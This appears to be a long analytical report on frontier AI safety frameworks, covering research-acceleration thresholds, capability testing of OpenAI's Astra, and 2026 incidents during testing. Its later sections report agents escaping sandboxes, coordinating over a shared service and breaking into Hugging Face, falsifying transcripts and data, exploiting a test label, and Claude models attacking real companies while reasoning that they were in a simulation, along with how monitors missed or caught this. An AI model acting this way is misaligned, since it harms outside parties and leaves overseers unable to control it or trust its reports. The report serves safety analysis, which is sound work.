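The acceleration route applies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a developer in an ordinary year trains with three times as much computing power and uses methods that are three times as efficient, which multiplies the "effective" scale of training by 9. A second ordinary year multiplies it by 9 again. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting both years into one, so the effective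 scale grows by about 81 times (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18 times (2 × 9).

This is a demanding test. If computing power still only tripled, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year (3 × 27 = 81), which would take three years at the ordinary rate. Anthropic also warns against confusing faster progress with more productive researchers. Engineers might write code twice as fast and still have to wait for the same slow experiments to finish.

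The acceleration route has several further conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models, so a short burst of fast progress cannot set the baseline. Adding staff or chips does not count as automation. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

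OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much further away. A model reaches it either by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months or by being a superhuman research agent. On Anthropic's example figures, that pace would multiply effective scale by about 59,000 (9⁵) over a full year. OpenAI relies on its High level for earlier warning. Google sets no figure for its acceleration level and requires only that progress accelerate "substantially".

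### When AI offsets a slowdown

A difficult case is when AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress continues at its usual pace. Suppose new chips arrive late and researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Without AI, effective scale would grow only 3-fold in a year instead of the usual 9-fold. That is half the usual rate, since two 3-fold increases make a 9-fold increase. If AI tools double the rate, growth returns to 9-fold a year, and a graph of progress shows nothing unusual.

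Since July, Anthropic has said explicitly that this does not cross its threshold. It reasons that the slowdown and the speed-up might keep cancelling out, leaving progress at its usual pace. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway process.

However, a company that watched only the overall rate of progress would have little warning of a sudden jump. In this example, the company depends on AI for half of its progress. If the chips then arrived and AI doubled the restored rate too, growth would jump from 9-fold a year to 81-fold, with no change in the model's abilities. The company would also need to track how much AI was contributing, even while total progress looked normal.

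Google's acceleration level would not apply either, because it requires progress to exceed historical rates. But OpenAI's High level could apply, because it depends on how much the model helps each researcher, regardless of overall progress.

### Revising the threshold in 2026

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then changed the definition of the research threshold in version 3.1, effective April 2. Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold. Version 3.4, effective July 8, changed it again after further discussion, particularly of the case in which progress stays constant. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has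 proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something staff can check.

The revisions suggest that Anthropic knew what it feared long before it could write a workable test for it. Both revisions are public, and the reasoning for the July one is coherent. But the July version also clarified that one kind of AI-driven speed-up would not count, just as Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold. The same edit can improve a definition and make it more convenient for the company, so outsiders have trouble telling which the company was doing.

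Anthropic's August Risk Report was an early test of the new wording. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

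METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

METR then studied Anthropic's progress up to October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But METR's estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) gave METR's overall range in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*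 as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

Readers of the same evidence drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. That same week, Anthropic had told investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In September it had judged that its newest model's effect on research speed was in line with current trends, and that the model remained well below its human researchers. Nobody in the dispute argues that the models can replace Anthropic's staff, so the disagreement is about the acceleration route.

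Better access would settle only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A large part of the problem is that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" without naming a benchmark or a method of calculation. With the benchmarks METR used, the choice of method alone can put the result above or below that threshold.

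Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold is considered "highly capable." Any heavily redacted Risk Report then requires an outside review, and the company's commitments related to competitors apply.

### Leaving a safety buffer

A threshold set exactly where a model becomes dangerous would give developers no time to prepare. They therefore need a safety buffer, a gap between the capability level that triggers a warning and the level they are worried about. The gap has to cover improvements between one test and the next, as well as abilities that testers failed to bring out but that users may discover later.

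Anthropic's first policy set a fixed buffer of 6× in effective compute, which combines computing power and better methods. On the figures in the policy's doubling example, ordinary growth of 9 times a year would use up the buffer in about ten months, and growth of 81 times a year would use it up in about five. A fixed buffer therefore gives a company less time as progress accelerates, when it needs that time most.

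Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. It explained that new research can make specific methods outdated, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the gap should be. Instead, it required testers to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further training and research would improve a model's results. By May 2025, its policy allowed Anthropic to keep the basic safeguards for a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

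The sixfold gap was a rough guess, and Anthropic was right that it could not defend the number as exact. It was still useful because staff could check whether they had kept that gap, whereas whether a model is "sufficiently far away" depends on who is judging and on how badly the company wants to release it.

Google has a more flexible system, which suits a fast-moving field. It sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, designed to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can lower the alert threshold or test more often. But it can also update the threshold after an alert, if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

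OpenAI's 2025 framework has no explicit buffer. OpenAI treats each test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of it. According to the critique, a safety test should instead establish a maximum, which a developer could estimate by adding a margin for better methods of drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI has since moved towards this approach. Its Frontier Governance Framework calls for "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra on August 7, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had definitely reached Critical.

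### Thresholds based on the probability of harm

A company could instead state how much risk it will accept, for instance by promising to keep the chance that its models contribute to a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 10,000 a year. This is closer to what the public cares about than any description of a model's abilities. A probability can reflect that the same ability is riskier with a hundred million users than with fifty vetted scientists, and less risky behind good safeguards. A stated limit would also let people compare AI with other hazards and argue openly about whether the limit is acceptable.

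The probability of harm is hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts in which it never happens. That is feasible for some software faults, but nobody can run 30,000 trials of a bioterrorist attack. Historical data is also of little use, because the models are new and keep changing.

An analyst can estimate the risk by breaking it into steps, but errors in the steps multiply. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to build a weapon with a model's help. One in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 100 of those succeeds where it would otherwise have failed. The result is one attack every thousand years. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack a year to one in a million years. A company under pressure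 to release a model could choose favourable figures within that range and still appear rigorous.

Capability thresholds are easier to use. Testers can examine an ability before release, when they have no data on real attacks, and the company can decide in advance which protections that ability requires. But these thresholds still contain an unstated judgement about acceptable risk. When OpenAI chose "meaningful" help to novices as its High level, it implicitly accepted some smaller amount of help without saying how much risk that would carry.

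The EU's Code of Practice goes further. It requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each danger they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They must also explain how the thresholds guide their decisions and why the approach keeps people safe, and add margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with this requirement and found that they mostly described their thresholds in words. The main numerical exceptions at Anthropic and OpenAI concerned the speed of AI research.

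xAI had set actual figures. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easy to check, but the institute found that xAI had not connected them to any specific threat scenario or safeguard. A model could pass the biology test and still give one determined person the answer that mattered, so a measurable threshold is not necessarily a threshold for risk.

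The two approaches work better together. A company can use a rough probability estimate to decide where to set a capability threshold, then test its models against that threshold. The estimate could be imprecise and still useful if the company published its assumptions and the range of possible error. OpenAI already estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its published risk tiers for these harms describe only what a model can do.

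## Testing a model before release

Before a capability threshold can affect a decision, testers have to turn it into tasks that a model either completes or fails. They cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they test the skills such an attack would take, in settings where success does no harm. Quick tests can cover every new version of a model but give only a rough indication of its abilities. The tests that come closest to the real danger take specialists days or months, so developers reserve these tests for the abilities they worry about most.

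### From quick screening to trials with people

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions that software can grade. They work well for screening, because a model that does badly on basic virology, even after testers have tried hard to improve its performance, is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced work. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could provide such guidance, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests.

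In harder task suites, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one called ExploitGym, which contains 869 known software flaws. For each flaw, the model has to build an attack that runs its own code on a separate target. Scoring is still automatic, because the model can get a secret string, called a flag, only by breaking in. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

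Cyber ranges are larger tests still. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges as simulated networks, built by experts, in which a model must carry out a whole chain of attacks from the first point of access. These ranges have lacked some of the protections of a well-defended company, such as staff who respond to attacks and penalties for setting off alarms. A model that completes a range has shown it can plan and persist, but its task was easier than the one an intruder would face at such a company.

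In expert-led assessments, specialists give the model a goal to achieve on real software and verify any apparent success. A single result can take days of skilled work, but it concerns a product that people use, and an expert can notice when a success depended on an unrealistic feature of the test.

In uplift trials, testers randomly assign people with little training to two groups, give the model to only one group, and compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task. This is the most direct test of whether a model helps novices, but small trials are hard to interpret. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. If the model had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. When OpenAI assessed Astra's biological abilities, it drew on earlier laboratory trials and said that further trials might change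 its conclusion.

Outside organisations run their own versions of these tests. They bring specialist knowledge and questions the developer has not seen, and they have less to gain from a quick release. Those that tested Astra included AISI, the security company Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

SecureBio's results show why it helps to use several methods. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of SecureBio's tests (65.9% against 66.5%, and 61.6% against 67.6%). SecureBio also asked the models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers without help. A version of Astra without trained refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for Sol. A developer that relied on the first two tests would have missed this improvement.

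### A biology test in detail

TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests in the Astra system card, uses questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures to test the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. OpenAI considers a lack of this knowledge one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientists had to change several steps so that a model could not answer by recalling the original. They wrote three questions for each procedure, each with a realistic mistake and a description of the failed result. The model had to find the mistake and correct it. After independent review, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

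Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test. OpenAI set its warning level at their 80th percentile, a score of 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, so it exceeded the warning level either way. With only twelve experts, though, the level depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests that OpenAI used for its High threshold in biology. On the fourth, which asked about errors in published procedures, it scored 45.4% even with refusals counted as correct, below the warning level of 54%. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as meeting the High threshold. That seems reasonable, because the tests show that Astra can give good advice but don't show whether a novice could follow it.

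OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical threshold, and Astra passed none of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it was hard to decide what score should count as a warning on three of these tests. It set provisional levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the results depend partly on expert judgement.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers did not give the model a fair chance. Testers try to rule out this explanation through elicitation. When they have done little of it, a failed test is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

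Elicitation starts with suitable tools and clear instructions. Testers may also let the model reason for longer, or they may build software that lets many copies of it share the work. OpenAI tried various such methods on Astra and still described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Trained refusals can also hide an ability. Another of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, also about knowledge that specialists rarely write down. Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. But it had declined to answer many questions, and counting each refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. Its real ability probably lies between the two figures, since it might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the safer choice when testing for danger.

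A developer can avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer everything. That version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score.

Computing power also limits elicitation. AISI tested several models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and plotted their progress against the number of tokens they used. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI gave three older models 15 attempts each at up to 10 million tokens but only 5 at up to 100 million. Longer attempts reveal more of what a model can do, and more attempts give a better estimate of how often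 it succeeds, but few testers can afford the computing power for both.

A model may also recognise a test or underperform in it, so a low score can mislead even when the testers have worked hard.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, which broadly means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. The preliminary results were strong but did not prove that Astra met the definition.

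OpenAI then gathered more evidence with ExploitBench, a public test. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a description, the vulnerable code and the later fix, and has five attempts to develop a working attack. It receives full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choice.

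This result looked less impressive once OpenAI examined how Astra had achieved it. The flaws were already public, so Astra's training data might have included them, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to complete the attack. This takes skill, but an attacker cannot rely on remembering old flaws when the target is up to date.

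OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws. Astra could not have memorised these from a public report, so they are better evidence than the perfect score. OpenAI tested Astra with the access it gives approved cyber defenders, so the results do not describe the standard public version.

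Other tests gave a similar picture. In the table, OpenAI ran the first two tests and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, without the original code; best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Achieve 226 attack goals on real software and hardware | 34 | 86 |
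| CyScenarioBench | Complete 10 long attack scenarios at least once | 6 | 9 |

The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts had Astra work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the model's research. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 additional agents to share the work.

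After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protective sandbox and could run code on the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

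OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Some outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, and that using it for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. In one browser attack, the testers had switched off the sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary computer.

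The difference may partly reflect effort, since OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total with dozens of helpers. Another possible explanation is that Astra can defeat some hardened systems but not others. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, and the expert assessments covered two. The wider tests included more targets, but many had weaker defences. The evidence that Astra can defeat a hardened system is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can defeat many. The Critical rating was still the prudent choice, because it brought stricter protections and the only remaining doubt was how many hardened systems Astra could break into.

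Almost three months after the release, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The models had their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) added that GPT-6.2 Astra faced no security team and that a setup error gave it a head start.

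### What twenty failures prove

A model that fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts may still be able to do it, because a model that succeeds fairly often could fail 20 times in a row by chance.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, it fails a single attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and fails 20 independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

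(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The test therefore cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

More attempts lower the bound, but slowly:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
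| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest group of Irregular's FrontierCyber test. If each challenge counts as a single independent attempt, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges. Small samples also make successes hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate.

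The same problem affects OpenAI's assessment of whether Astra could speed up AI research. In one test, OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, and OpenAI judged this to be below its High threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were in that range, it would be uncertain whether the model was above or below it.

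These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and the test works. If a tool is broken, all 20 attempts may fail for the same reason, and another 80 would add no information. The bound also applies only to the setup that testers used, so it does not cover what a model could do with better tools or ten times the computing power.

Faults in a test can be hard to spot. In one OpenAI biology test, a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one was correct. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from a label containing the words "single_true", which the test's designers had left in the software. Staff found the label by reading records of what the models had done, which takes much longer than reading the scores. Astra scored 0% on the test, compared with 7.6% for the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has retired the test.

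### When models outgrow their tests

A test becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and it is considering retiring two of its biology tests. SRE-Bench was already saturated when it first appeared in an OpenAI system card, the one for Astra. Astra solved 99.2% of it, which leaves the next model almost no room to score higher.

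A saturated test can still indicate that a model may be dangerous, but not how far past the threshold the model is or whether a newer model needs stronger safeguards than the last one.

METR has had similar trouble with one of the field's best-known measures, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most tasks behind the original measure had taken human contractors eight hours or less. By then, some models were completing longer tasks.

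Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range extends from most of a working day to more than a working week. Cotra explained that it was so wide because the model had nearly saturated the set of tasks, which included few very long ones. METR had also had to guess how long many of the long tasks would take a person, because nobody had been timed doing them.

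The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much these human times matter. A systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every variation. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about the trend but much less sure about any particular model's horizon. This is awkward for safety frameworks because most of their thresholds depend on what a particular model can do.

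METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. They are hard to measure partly because a computer can check whether a program runs but cannot easily check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

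Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described two of the tasks METR used to test models' judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still have much room to improve on these tasks, but marking them takes skilled people's time. As models improve, more of the tests that still distinguish between them may be this slow to mark.

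### How much time testers get

The length of testing affects what testers can find. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser assessment after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure. Testers also need time to review what a model did, fix faulty tests, and build new ones when the old ones are too easy or contaminated.

A drawback of longer testing is that models keep changing in the meantime. In METR's original time-horizon chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, task length would almost triple during a six-month trial.

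In 2024, Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month rounds of testing so that its staff would not have to rush elicitation, although the longer interval allows more progress between tests. At the ordinary pace in Anthropic's example, 9-fold a year, the effective scale of training grows about 1.7-fold in three months and 3-fold in six. If progress doubled in speed, it would grow 9-fold in six months. Six months was sensible in 2024, but it would be a long time to leave a model untested if AI research accelerated that much. A developer could keep thorough assessments at longer intervals, run quick automated tests in between, and bring an assessment forward if the scores jumped.

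Competition can also shorten testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one recalled that testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with a model called o3. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

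At least some outside testers still had very little time in 2026. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including only two days of high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. AISI, which also had limited time for part of its work before the release, could not finish its tests of how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks, and it warned that the short time had limited the depth of its analysis. Irregular did not say how long its testing lasted, but it praised OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it was able to carry out.

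Automation lets testers find rare behaviour in a short period by repeating a task far more times than they could by hand. In its three days, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times in its basic form and 20,000 more times with changed instructions. Astra falsified data in 17 of the basic runs.

But testers can run a test many times without understanding the results. Apollo had only a short testing period, and partly for that reason it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. AISI found that Astra attacked targets it was not permitted to attack in some simulated hacking exercises. AISI was still running further experiments to learn what this implied about real situations when OpenAI published the system card.

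Developers could give outsiders more time by sending them an earlier version of the model. But training continues after that, so the released model may have abilities that the early version lacked. A sensible compromise is to let outsiders build and refine their tests on an early version, then repeat the most important ones on the final model. Testing organisations also have limited staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may take some time to measure a model after its release, or may not measure it at all.

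## Dangers during training and internal use

Testing a model can be dangerous. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, usually with its normal restrictions switched off. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during such tests. A check at public release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins.

### What can go wrong before release

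A model that can run code may act on real systems even when only the company's staff can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, that staff tried on a public contest for training small language models. They told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

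Someone could also steal a model before its release. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, so withholding it from the public doesn't prevent the thief from misusing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company decided in April that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

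A model may also do a lot of research before outsiders see it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Running time doesn't measure useful output, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an unreleased model with a hidden flaw could write code for its successor, or help test it, before anyone outside the company had examined either model.

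### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test in which models exploit known software flaws to retrieve a secret flag. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it adds to customer versions to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, to have no contact with the internet or other agents.

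The agents got around both restrictions. They used a shared internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

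The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (the later Astra assessment used 869), and METR considers many of the tasks involved impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had worked out the flag by cheating but expected the scoring system to check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flag, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

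OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw some unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. A security alert on June 27 led staff to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, although the leaders responsible for the response did not understand that agents were working together. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

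OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that both its training and its safeguards had failed. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the attack looked like. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the test, since they received a relevant one in June and let the test continue.

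Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its monitors use. METR's figures are approximate because a team of three had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

### Anthropic's four incidents

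OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, which later tested Astra. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

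| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
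| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

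In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. By September 9, it had changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

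Anthropic had been relying on the configuration of the test environment as its only barrier. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its coverage was weakest for tests run by outside partners. Its pre-release alignment audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Other developers probably have similar problems. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

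### New rules for training and testing

Both companies paused some training while they changed their procedures. OpenAI now requires monitoring during evaluations as well as reinforcement learning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Any use of Astra with tools must be monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also strengthened its sandboxes so that a single compromised program should not be enough to open a route to the internet.

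Anthropic built a system that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It uses a modified version in higher-risk reinforcement learning, designed to avoid training models to evade the monitor. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several new practices:

- check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation;
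- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout;
- phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access").

The last of these addresses a weakness in the earlier exercises. A model told it has no internet access may, on finding a connection, conclude that everything it reaches is fake.

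More monitoring will not catch everything. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training tasks could produce this kind of behaviour. It trained an experimental model on 80 sets of tasks that models could pass by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that fixing training tasks helps.

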